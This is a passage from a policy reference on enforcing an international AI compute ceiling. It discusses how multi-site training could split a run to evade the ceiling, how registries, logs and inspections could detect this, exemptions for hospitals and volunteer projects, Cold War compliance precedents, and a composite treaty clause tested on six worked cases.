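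Random inspections are also more likely to catch an evader who uses more sites. Suppose a registry lists 500 lawful sites with 16 chips each, plus the evader's sites, and inspectors visit 18 sites a year at random. If the evader has two sites, the inspectors have a 7% chance of visiting at least one in a year. If the evader has 34, the chance is 70%. But a visit would prove little if inspectors could only count the chips.

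### From one site to the whole run

Inspectors can learn much more from files and logs than from the hardware. In DiLoCo, every site receives the same merged parameters at the end of each round. If inspectors find nearly identical parameters at two sites, the two models almost certainly share an ancestor. That alone doesn't prove joint training, because both owners might have downloaded the same open model. But copies trained separately would keep diverging, while copies in a joint run would match again after each merger. A series of dated checkpoints from both sites would distinguish the two cases.

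Evidence from one site is sometimes enough to prove the total. Suppose inspectors find 16 H100s that have been running for 200 days. At the speed assumed in the draft agreement, the chips could have performed at most 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP, well below the ceiling. But the site also has a checkpoint of a 91-billion-parameter model, which according to its log has trained on 2 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, that took 6 × 9.1 × 10^10 × 2 × 10^12, or about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP. The model is over the ceiling, and about three-quarters of the computing must have taken place somewhere else.

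The log is the weak point. Inspectors can count the parameters in the file, but the file does not record how many tokens the model was trained on. Testing the model gives only a rough estimate, because training methods differ in efficiency. The owner might also say that someone else did most of the training before the treaty. Inspectors could check a detailed log by taking two successive checkpoints and repeating some of the training between them, as Baker and colleagues propose for declared jobs. If the log is missing, they have to find enough other sites to calculate the total compute from the hardware. In this example, they would need at least four sites of the same size that had run for as long.

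### Duties that make proof possible

A clause can make the link between sites easier to prove by requiring owners to create and keep the necessary evidence before anyone suspects them:

- Registers. Each state should list all the AI chips in its territory, including those in sites too small for monitoring, with their serial numbers, owner, user and address. In servers of eight, the world's 20 million chips would come to about 2.5 million entries.
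- Transfer notices. Owners should report every sale, loan, move, loss and disposal. The draft agreement already requires notice of planned transfers, but a registry also has to know about chips that break or disappear.
- Training records. For each model, the developer should record the starting checkpoint, the number of parameters and tokens, the dates, the chips used and any outside source of updates. Very small training jobs could be exempt only if they do not contribute to a larger model.
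- Rental records. Cloud providers should keep each customer's total operations, rate of computing, bandwidth and data exchange, and send the totals to the Technical Body.

Ten years would be a reasonable minimum for keeping training records, because a checkpoint stays usable long after the run that produced it.

The treaty needs a separate rule for access to linked sites once the first site is discovered. If inspectors visited the sites one by one, operators of the later ones would have time to delete files. A Decoupled DiLoCo run could also continue after losing one site, so Rahman recommends coordinated inspections. The clause could read: "Where evidence indicates that a site has contributed to training elsewhere, each Party concerned shall preserve the chips, files and records at all linked sites in its territory and admit inspectors to them at the same time." Shared ownership, shared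 funding, shared model files or exchanges of data should each be enough to treat sites as linked. If the sites are in several countries, the Technical Body would have to notify all the governments at the same time.

Failing to keep records or refusing access should be a violation in itself. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors can treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a deeper violation, and that a treaty can also define the refusal itself as a procedural violation. An owner who has run 16 chips for 200 days and cannot produce a log would then have broken the treaty, even if inspectors never found a second site.

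## Protecting lawful multi-site training and ruling on doubtful cases

The duties to register chips and keep training records would also fall on people who train across several sites for reasons unrelated to any treaty, such as a shortage of electricity, rules against moving their data, or the lack of a large computer of their own. A clause that treats every linked site as suspect would harm them much as American structuring law harmed restaurants and petrol stations whose cash was lawfully earned.

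### Three lawful reasons to train across sites

In October 2025, Microsoft started up a data centre in Atlanta and linked it to one in Wisconsin, roughly 700 miles away according to GeekWire, so that both can work on a single training job. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* explains that the company had to spread the work because of land and power. Local opposition also makes very large sites harder to build. Observer's *The Fight Over Data Centers* (2026) reports that at least 75 American projects, worth about $130 billion, were blocked or delayed in the first quarter of 2026.

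Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a hypothetical run across 23 sites, each near a power plant with spare capacity. Linking the sites with 4,800 kilometres of fibre, including the network equipment, would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres. American grid operators take more than 55 months to process connection requests above 200 megawatts, so smaller sites can be quicker to connect. Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer one large campus wherever they can get the power.

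An inspector can check this reason against grid applications and electricity contracts. It is much less believable for 32 H100s, which draw only about 42 kilowatts. Large developers would also have little need to link campuses under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. Epoch AI estimates that Microsoft's Atlanta site could train at 3 × 10^20 FLOP/s, and at that speed the site alone would reach the draft's ceiling in under an hour. Protection for linked campuses therefore matters mainly in treaties with much higher ceilings.

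Hospitals are often not allowed to pool their patients' records. In a 2022 study in *Nature Communications*, Pati and colleagues trained a model to outline brain tumours on scans of 6,314 patients at 71 sites on six continents. Each site trained on its own scans and shared only its updates to the model. The final model was 33% better than one trained on public data at outlining the part of the tumour that surgeons would target. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* predicts that the same approach will make other private data, such as car telemetry, available for training without moving it across borders.

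A model of this kind needs far less than 10^22 FLOP, but the draft's hardware rule could still cover the hospitals because it also counts chips at separate sites that work together. If each site used one A100, the 71 sites would have about 22 H100-equivalents, which is over the limit of 16. Even with one 24 GB graphics card each, they would have 1,704 GB of memory, which is over the limit of 1,280 GB. Their governments would have to place these chips in declared facilities open to inspection.

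Volunteers and small firms pool their machines because none of them could train a large model alone. *Agora* (2026) describes one such model, Pluralis-8B, which has 8.6 billion parameters. In 40 days, 330 contributing machines, mostly with consumer graphics cards, trained it on 500 billion tokens. By the usual formula, this took 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP, so the draft would require approval from American and Chinese inspectors "physically present at the training facility", even though Pluralis-8B had no such facility. Yet 16 H100s in one unregistered office could have done the same computation in about 19 days.

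### Four ways to protect them

The simplest remedy is a minimum total below which compute at separate sites is not added together. A minimum of 10^22 FLOP would exempt the hospitals but not Pluralis-8B. Like the exemption for small developers under the purpose clause, it has to depend on the planned total for the whole model. It should also cover the hardware rule, with a cap on the chips involved, for example: "Chips at separate sites do not form a covered chip cluster merely because they jointly train models below the Monitored Threshold, provided that together they do not exceed 32 H100-equivalents." A group of that size would still need a year to reach 10^24 FLOP.

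Above the minimum, a treaty could offer a safe harbour to anyone who declares a multi-site run in advance. The declaration would list the sites, the starting checkpoint, the planned total compute and the dates. Inspectors would then not treat the use of several sites as a sign of evasion, and small sites could stay where they are. The protection would end if the run departed from the declaration, and it would never permit total compute above the ceiling. Similarly, under the US National Cooperative Research Act of 1984, companies that notify the authorities of joint research can still face antitrust claims, but they pay only actual damages instead of three times that amount.

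Licences would suit groups that train together repeatedly. A licence would name the participants, cap their combined chips and make one organisation answerable for the records. According to Lidin and colleagues, INTELLECT-1 and Consilience admitted only approved participants, so such a licence would have worked for them, but not for Covenant-72B, which anyone could join. For open projects, a licence could instead require each newcomer to register its chips before its updates count. That would end anonymous participation, which some of these projects value, but a treaty that depends on counting chips can hardly allow anonymity. There is usually someone to hold the licence. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* found in 2025 that no training network was yet fully decentralised, though that was a stated goal.

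A binding advance ruling would help people who do not know whether a rule covers them. An applicant would describe a planned arrangement, and the Coalition Technical Body would decide which parts count together toward the compute threshold. American taxpayers can get private letter rulings on similar terms. These rulings bind the tax authority if the facts are as described, but other taxpayers cannot rely on them.

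Scher and colleagues' Article VIII lets researchers and organisations ask the Technical Body whether their research is restricted, but nobody has an equivalent right to ask whether several sites form a cluster or several runs count as one. Article IV's exceptions for medical technology concern the size of a run and would not settle where hospitals may keep their chips. Extending the Article VIII procedure to Articles IV and V would be a small change.

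| Remedy | Hospitals | Pluralis-8B | Linked campuses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum total | Exempt | Too large | Too large | Depends on an honest plan |
| Advance declaration | Not needed | Works if contributors register | Works well | A false declaration provides cover unless inspectors check it |
| Licence | Useful for repeated projects | Ends anonymous participation | Adds little | Slow, and favours established groups |
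| Advance ruling | Useful if the project grows | Useful | Useful for new arrangements | Evaders can use it to test the rule |

The minimum and the declaration should settle most cases, because neither requires an official's decision each time. The Technical Body should rule only on real projects with named participants, and publish only summaries of its rulings, to discourage people from testing the rule.

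### Should a treaty restrict research on decentralised training?

Scher and colleagues defend the draft's restrictions on this research by arguing that dangerous training is much harder to prevent when developers can use chips scattered in small clusters. Research results are also hard to take back, while a government can still seize chips after somebody misuses them.

People who build decentralised training systems aim to widen access. *Agora* asks whether thousands of consumer devices could train a frontier model, with "anyone free to contribute compute and share the result". *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) acknowledges that governments can control AI through compute because it is detectable and its supply is concentrated, and says that a decentralised protocol "attacks this bottleneck directly". Supporters see this as reducing the power of a few companies,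 while a treaty inspector would see the same effect as removing the means of enforcement, so more precise drafting can't fully resolve the dispute.

Some opponents think control would fail anyway. Ball warned in Hyperdimensional that governments that treat AI as something they can control will push development "into the dark", as in the war on drugs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports a broader objection from Mueller, who regards AI computing as "just distributed computing" and thinks governing it would require total control of all such infrastructure. Mueller's objection, like Ball's case against thresholds, goes too far for a threshold of 10^26 FLOP but is closer to the truth for one of 10^24.

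Scher and colleagues cite American restrictions on cryptography, which lasted until 1996, as a precedent for controlling research. The precedent is not very encouraging, because the encryption program PGP spread around the world from 1991, while those restrictions were in force. Research on decentralised training is already public, and Epoch AI examined more than 100 papers on it. Google wants the same methods for its data centres, and DiLoCo is closely related to the methods hospitals use.

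A ban would do little to protect a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, because existing methods are already good enough for two sites. It could matter more for methods that split one large model among many small machines. In *Agora*, each machine can hold only some of the layers, and a compression technique cuts the data passing between machines about a hundredfold. If that worked for much larger models, the treaty's limit on each site's memory would be much less useful.

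The draft divides restricted research into "prohibited" work and "controlled" work, the second of which may continue under monitoring. Controlled status seems right for methods that split large models over slow connections, because the Technical Body needs to know how well these methods work and inspectors need researchers who can test them. Other research on linking sites could stay unrestricted, since restricting it would burden hospitals and data centres for little gain in enforcement.

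### How the United States and the Soviet Union handled ambiguous conduct

Advance rulings help people who ask first, but a government that has already seen something suspicious in another's territory needs a place to raise it before calling it a violation. The United States and the Soviet Union created the Standing Consultative Commission in 1972 to consider questions of compliance with their missile treaties, including situations that "may be considered ambiguous". Delegations met in private at least twice a year, and neither side could publish the proceedings without the other's consent.

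The commission worked well when a government could explain its conduct or easily change it. In 1973, the United States asked about new Soviet silos that might have been for banned missiles. The Soviet Union said they were launch control centres, and by 1977 the Americans had seen enough to agree. The United States also complained that the Soviet Union seemed to be testing an air defence radar against long-range missiles. The tests stopped soon afterwards, and in 1978 the two sides agreed on what counted as such a test. The Soviet Union objected to shelters that hid work on American missile silos, and the United States made the shelters smaller.

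It failed over the large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, which American intelligence found in 1983. The treaty allowed early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outwards. The Soviet Union said the radar was for tracking objects in space and did not admit the violation until 1989. No explanation could make the radar's location lawful, and the only real remedy was to give up an expensive installation.

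The commission could not impose a decision on either side, and the draft agreement has a similar weakness. Article XI lets a state raise "ambiguous situations" and gives the other state 36 hours to acknowledge the concern and five days to explain. That is much faster than four years, but a large facility could finish a prohibited run in well under five days. If the explanation does not resolve the concern, the Executive Council decides whether there was a violation. But its active decisions require consensus, so the United States or China could apparently block a finding against itself. A suspected state should at least have to pause the disputed training until it has answered.

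The commission's practice of turning disputes into agreed definitions is also worth copying. If two governments settle whether certain linked sites form a cluster, the Technical Body should add the answer to its guidance, without naming the sites, so that governments can refer to it in later disputes.

### Changing the limits

Article III of the draft lets the head of the Technical Body immediately change the training thresholds, the size of a covered cluster or the boundaries of restricted research if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lasts thirty days. After that it needs the Executive Council's approval, and any member can veto it.

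Several details need work:

- The emergency power does not expressly cover the rules for adding up sites and runs. If someone found a new way to split training, the Technical Body might have to use the slower procedure.
- The draft does not specify whether a council member's general veto can end an emergency change before the thirty days are over, or whether the head can reissue a change that has lapsed.
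- A training threshold can change overnight, but hardware can't move that fast. If the cluster limit fell from 16 to 8, the owner of 12 H100s would be in violation immediately. Owners should have time to register, provided they stop training in the meantime.

Scher and colleagues defend numerical limits as a way to prevent disputes over what vague words mean. They cite the 1974 treaty that capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. Companies can also plan with a numerical limit in mind, and inspectors can apply it without judging anyone's motives.

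A fixed compute threshold becomes weaker as training methods improve, which is the argument for a standard that officials can update. The draft provides for a review conference every three years. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, a given amount of computing would achieve by each conference what took 27 times as much at the previous one. Tests of newly trained models, which Article XIII allows, could reveal this sooner. But a broad standard such as "training that could produce dangerous capabilities" would leave developers unsure what it covers and give rival governments more to argue about.

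A number with a procedure for changing it is better than either extreme. Under the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances, if members can't reach consensus, a qualified majority can tighten the limits on listed chemicals, and the change binds every member without new ratification. The draft makes tightening harder, because a single veto restores the old limit after thirty days. An emergency reduction could instead last six months, while any increase would still need consensus.

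Any automatic adjustment to a safety ceiling would have to lower it over time to offset better algorithms. Ball notes that California's SB 1047 combined its compute threshold with a cost of $100 million, which effectively raised the threshold as computing became cheaper. If a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP fell threefold every year, it would reach 10^22 FLOP in a little over four years and would then prohibit Pluralis-8B.

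Some people think the hardware limit is already too low. One critic calculated that 16 H100s would need about 2,000 years to match the largest current training runs, which use about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Because those runs have not caused a catastrophe, the critic would allow about 64 H100s. Even with algorithms ten times better, that many would take around 50 years to match the largest current runs.

The calculation uses today's largest models as the danger level, but the draft's ceiling is 500 times lower. At the chip speed the draft assumes, a single unregistered site with 64 H100s would reach that ceiling in about six months. The critic also assumes that the site works alone and that algorithms improve only tenfold, a gain that would take about two years at the recent rate. Raising the limit to 64 therefore makes sense only if negotiators also choose a much higher ceiling. With a ceiling of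 10^24 FLOP, keeping the limit at 16 and exempting small joint projects like the hospitals' would be better.

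## Testing a complete clause on worked cases

Finally, a complete clause needs an exemption for small joint projects. The text below is a composite written for this reference, and no government or institute has proposed it. It keeps the numbers from the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues but replaces the draft's rules on which runs and chips count together.

1. A model's total is all the computing that anyone, anywhere, has spent on training it and the models, checkpoints and updates from which its parameters derive. Shared ancestors count once. Computing that generates data for the model counts unless the data was public before training began. The total may not exceed 10^24 FLOP. For a model older than this Agreement, only later computing counts, and it may not exceed 10^23 FLOP.
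2. Each Party shall declare in advance any training that will take a model's total above 10^22 FLOP, and any AI chips above 16 H100-equivalents that work together or have one controller. It shall halt training that passes a limit in paragraph 1. These duties apply whatever anyone intended, and being below one threshold removes no duty attached to another.
3. A Party commits a violation if it exceeds those limits, or permits others to, while knowing or recklessly disregarding the total. It also commits a violation if it divides training or chips, or permits others to, with the aim of avoiding a limit or a declaration.
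4. Each Party is responsible for training on chips in its territory, for training anywhere that it conducts, funds, directs or staffs, and for training anywhere that its nationals or companies conduct or control. Control means owning at least half, directing the work, or paying for it in return for a say in it or a right to the model.
5. No Party shall defeat these limits through another state or person, by relabelling training or chips, or by any other indirect means.
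6. No Party shall conduct or permit training of any size with the aim of producing a model above the limits, however the organisers divide the work. In judging that aim, the Technical Body shall consider whether the computing and the layout of sites fit the stated purpose.
7. Owners shall register every AI chip. Developers shall keep each model's starting checkpoint, running total, training log and list of sites for ten years. Cloud providers shall report each customer's owners and total computing. Inspectors may visit all linked sites at the same time, as one inspection.
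8. Chips at separate sites need no declaration under paragraph 2, whoever owns them, if they jointly train only models with planned totals below 10^22 FLOP and together do not exceed 32 H100-equivalents. If a developer declares a multi-site run in advance, the use of several sites is not evidence of evasion.

Paragraph 1 extends the lineage rule in California's SB 53 to training by anyone, and takes the rule on shared ancestors from Erben and colleagues. The end of paragraph 2 applies the lesson of Iran's undeclared uranium. Paragraphs 2 and 3 separate the duty to stop from the finding of guilt because American agents seized lawfully earned cash before asking why its owners had split it. Paragraph 4 goes beyond the US Treasury's 50% rule, which misses partners who direct or pay, and the Chemical Weapons Convention's rule on nationals abroad, which leaves out companies. Paragraph 5 names two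 routes before its catch-all because of SALT II, and paragraph 6 follows the Convention's general purpose criterion.

The verdicts below assume that inspectors can prove the facts, and that each H100 performs 10^15 FLOP/s, as in the draft's own calculation.

| Case | Total | Draft agreement | Composite clause | Intended result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Forty linked sites | 2 × 10^25 FLOP | Violation | Violation | Yes |
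| 2. Twelve rounds on an old model | 1.08 × 10^24 FLOP | Lawful if inspectors approve each round | Over the limit in the second round | Yes |
| 3. Three companies, one hidden owner | 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP | Violation, but unclear which state answers | Violation; hosts and the owner's state answer | Yes |
| 4. Ministry pays for a run abroad | 5 × 10^24 FLOP | Arguable | Violation by the paying state | Yes |
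| 5. Twelve hospitals | 10^21 FLOP on 24 chips | Lawful run, but the chips need a declared facility | Lawful where they are | Yes |
| 6. Eight models merged | 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP | Probably lawful | Over the limit | Only partly |

The clause handles case 6 badly. In cases 1 and 4 it gives the right legal answer, but inspectors could easily fail to get the evidence they need.

### Forty linked sites for a year

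Forty sites with 16 H100s each have 640 chips. At 10^15 FLOP per second per chip, they perform about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in a year, which is 20 times the ceiling. At the 37% efficiency that Rahman estimates for 34 sites, the result would match about 7 × 10^24 FLOP in a single cluster, but both texts count operations performed, so this adjustment doesn't lower the total.

The draft's phrase "networked to perform workloads together" and its definition of a training run already forbid this run. The composite clause also forbids it, through the word "updates" in paragraph 1.

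The clause's advantage is in inspection. Under Article X of the draft, a country has to accept at most 20 challenge inspections a year, and the Executive Council must approve each by consensus. If every site counts separately, inspectors could visit only 20 of the forty sites in a year. Paragraph 7 counts a visit to all linked sites as one inspection, although the United States or China could still block it. Three linked sites would be enough to prove the excess, because each performs about 5 × 10^23 FLOP in a year, for a total of about 1.5 × 10^24.

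Finding the first site is harder, though hardware repairs may help. Meta had about one failure per 50,000 chip-hours while training Llama 3.1-405B, according to figures Rahman cites. At that rate, 640 chips would have about 110 failures in a year, nearly three per site, and some would need a technician or a replacement chip. With 90 people involved and the rates assumed earlier for each site and person, the chance of discovery is 57%, or 8% if both rates are ten times lower.

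### Twelve rounds on an old model

A developer takes a model that predates the treaty and trains it in twelve rounds of 9 × 10^22 FLOP each. The rounds total 1.08 × 10^24 FLOP, almost eleven times the draft's post-training limit. The draft applies that limit to each "post-training run", so every round can go ahead if inspectors approve it. Article IV also lets the Technical Body pause a run, but that depends on whether the model shows worrying capabilities, not on its total FLOP.

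Under the composite clause, the developer reaches the limit after the first 10^22 FLOP of the second round. This result depends on the words "only later computing counts". If the rounds are declared, the evidence is good. Article IV entitles the Technical Body to checkpoints, including the final model, so inspectors can compare the end of one round with the start of the next.

A dishonest developer might declare one round and claim that the other eleven were answering users' queries. At a registered facility with 1,600 H100s, each round would take about 16 hours. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested whether a meter on the facility's power supply could recognise training in which the chips keep in step. In simulation, the method detected at least 96% of runs that the operator did not try to hide, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The most effective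 of eight evasion strategies hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day the method still caught at least 87% of those runs. In small-scale training, that strategy also required 93–267% more compute to produce an equally good model. These results need confirmation at a real data centre, but they suggest that hiding eleven rounds would be much harder than hiding one.

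The limit also burdens honest developers. A company that updates an old model with 2 × 10^22 FLOP a year would use up the allowance in five years and then need an exception.

### Three companies with one hidden owner

Three companies in different countries each perform 4 × 10^23 FLOP and exchange updates on one model, for a total of 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. This total exceeds the limit in both texts, whoever owns the companies. Under the draft, the companies would also exceed a limit if they trained the model in turn, because the second and third stages would each use four times the compute allowed for post-training.

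Finding the hidden owner also gives inspectors grounds to compare the three models, and it identifies another state that is responsible under paragraph 4, along with the three hosts. The draft lets each government blame another. But common ownership doesn't prove a joint run. To prove one, inspectors need matching checkpoints or records of the exchanges. If the companies had trained three separate models from the same recipe, each model's total would be 4 × 10^23 FLOP and all three would be lawful.

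Cloud records can supply the first lead. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes calculating each customer's compute from the chips it rented and how long it used them. For 300 H100s running for about 15 days, the result is 4 × 10^23 FLOP.

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* suggests warnings when a customer reaches 50% and 80% of a threshold. Here those levels are 5 × 10^23 and 8 × 10^23 FLOP. If the three companies bought only the computing for this run, none would trigger a warning alone. With their totals pooled, the second warning would come when each had performed about 2.7 × 10^23 FLOP, with a third of the work left. In practice, development can take two to four times the computing of the final run, so warnings would come earlier but would also flag many lawful customers.

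Pooling compute by owner fails when the owner is hidden. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore advises verifiers to assume that different customers' workloads may all belong to one actor. Verifiers would then have to compare traffic between customers over periods long enough to catch infrequent exchanges. According to *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, the sites that trained INTELLECT-1 exchanged data only once every 38 minutes, so a sample of a few minutes could easily miss the connection between them.

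*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) raises the further objection that Seferis and Fist's method for detecting split runs fails if customers can make training look like other work. Paragraph 7 is less vulnerable to this because providers report all of a customer's computing, whatever its label. However, this means inspectors have to question more customers who have done nothing wrong.

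### A ministry that pays for a run abroad

The ministry's run of 5 × 10^24 FLOP is five times the ceiling, and about 1,000 H100s could complete it in 58 days. Article IV of the draft does not clearly cover a run abroad that a state only pays for.

An accuser could try to combine Article II's presumption about superintelligence with Article I, which forbids a Party to "seek to develop" it "by any means". The ministry would reply that Article IV does not bind the host, so the run violated nothing. The draft is clearer about the host than about the state that pays, because Article XII allows members to act against dangerous development in a non-party, with military force as a last resort.

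Under the composite clause, the case against the ministry's state rests on the word "funds" in paragraph 4. The accuser must also show that the ministry knew how large the run would be or recklessly disregarded its size. A contract for the run would probably prove this, but a general research grant might not.

The host has no duty to admit inspectors, and 1,000 H100s draw only about 1.3 megawatts, too little for satellites to identify reliably. Evidence would have to come from payments, staff or chip purchases. Members can stop the funding and withdraw their own staff, but they can't order the laboratory to stop.

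The MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that an agreement can work without every state joining, because a coalition that controls advanced chips, chip factories and cloud access can deter and detect projects outside it. The argument is more convincing for very large projects than for this one, which needs only one in 20,000 of the world's AI chips. Article VI of the draft relies on members refusing to sell chips to non-parties, but the host may already have enough.

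### Twelve hospitals

Twelve hospitals with two H100s each have 24 chips and 1,920 GB of memory in total. They could perform 10^21 FLOP in about 12 hours. The run is too small to need approval under the draft. But the chips together exceed the registration limit, as with the 71 sites in the brain tumour study, and would have to be in declared facilities.

Paragraph 8 protects the hospitals because they have few enough chips and a small enough planned total. The words "whoever owns them" matter because a public health service might own all twelve hospitals and would otherwise count as one controller of 24 chips. The hospitals need only their chip registrations, a training plan and an ordinary log.

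The exemption also creates a risk. Rahman's two-site configuration for 10^24 FLOP has exactly 32 H100s, and its owner could falsely claim to be training a small model. The run would still be unlawful, but the owner could avoid declaring the chips until an inspector asked for the log.

### Eight models merged at the end

Training eight models with 2 × 10^23 FLOP each takes 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP in total. The draft requires approval for each run, but each is below its ceiling. Merging the models by averaging their parameters is probably not a training run under Article II, which refers to "gradient-based or other search/learning methods", because averaging is just arithmetic. If each model has about 41 billion parameters, the merger takes roughly 3 × 10^11 additions, fewer than an H100 can perform in a millisecond.

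The composite clause adds up the compute used for all eight components because the merged parameters "derive" from all of them. If the developers declared the runs, the Technical Body can obtain the checkpoints and test whether the merged model is their average. If they didn't, the evidence is very weak, because sixteen H100s could train one of the models in about 145 days and the eight unregistered sites would exchange no data until the end. Paragraph 6 would cover a plan to merge the models, but inspectors would have to find the plan.

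More basically, the total poorly measures what the merger achieves. Averaging models usually gives a bad model if they began from different random values, but it works much better if they share a base. Suppose all eight models start from one base of 10^23 FLOP, and each adds another 10^23. Because the base counts once, the total is 9 × 10^23 FLOP, just under the ceiling. The clause would allow this merger even though it is more likely to work than the merger of separately started models, which the clause would forbid.

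The clause also provides no good remedy when the eight models are public and a stranger merges them. Paragraph 2 requires the state to halt training, but the merger is already over, and the stranger may not have known the totals. The clause does not cover a system that keeps the eight models separate and sends each question to the most suitable one, either.

Changing the counting rule would not fix all of this. Negotiators could require a declaration before anyone merges models whose separate totals add up to more than 10^24 FLOP, counting any shared base in each total, and let the Technical Body test the merged model. Article XIII of the draft already allows tests of models "created via declared training", but it would need to mention mergers too.
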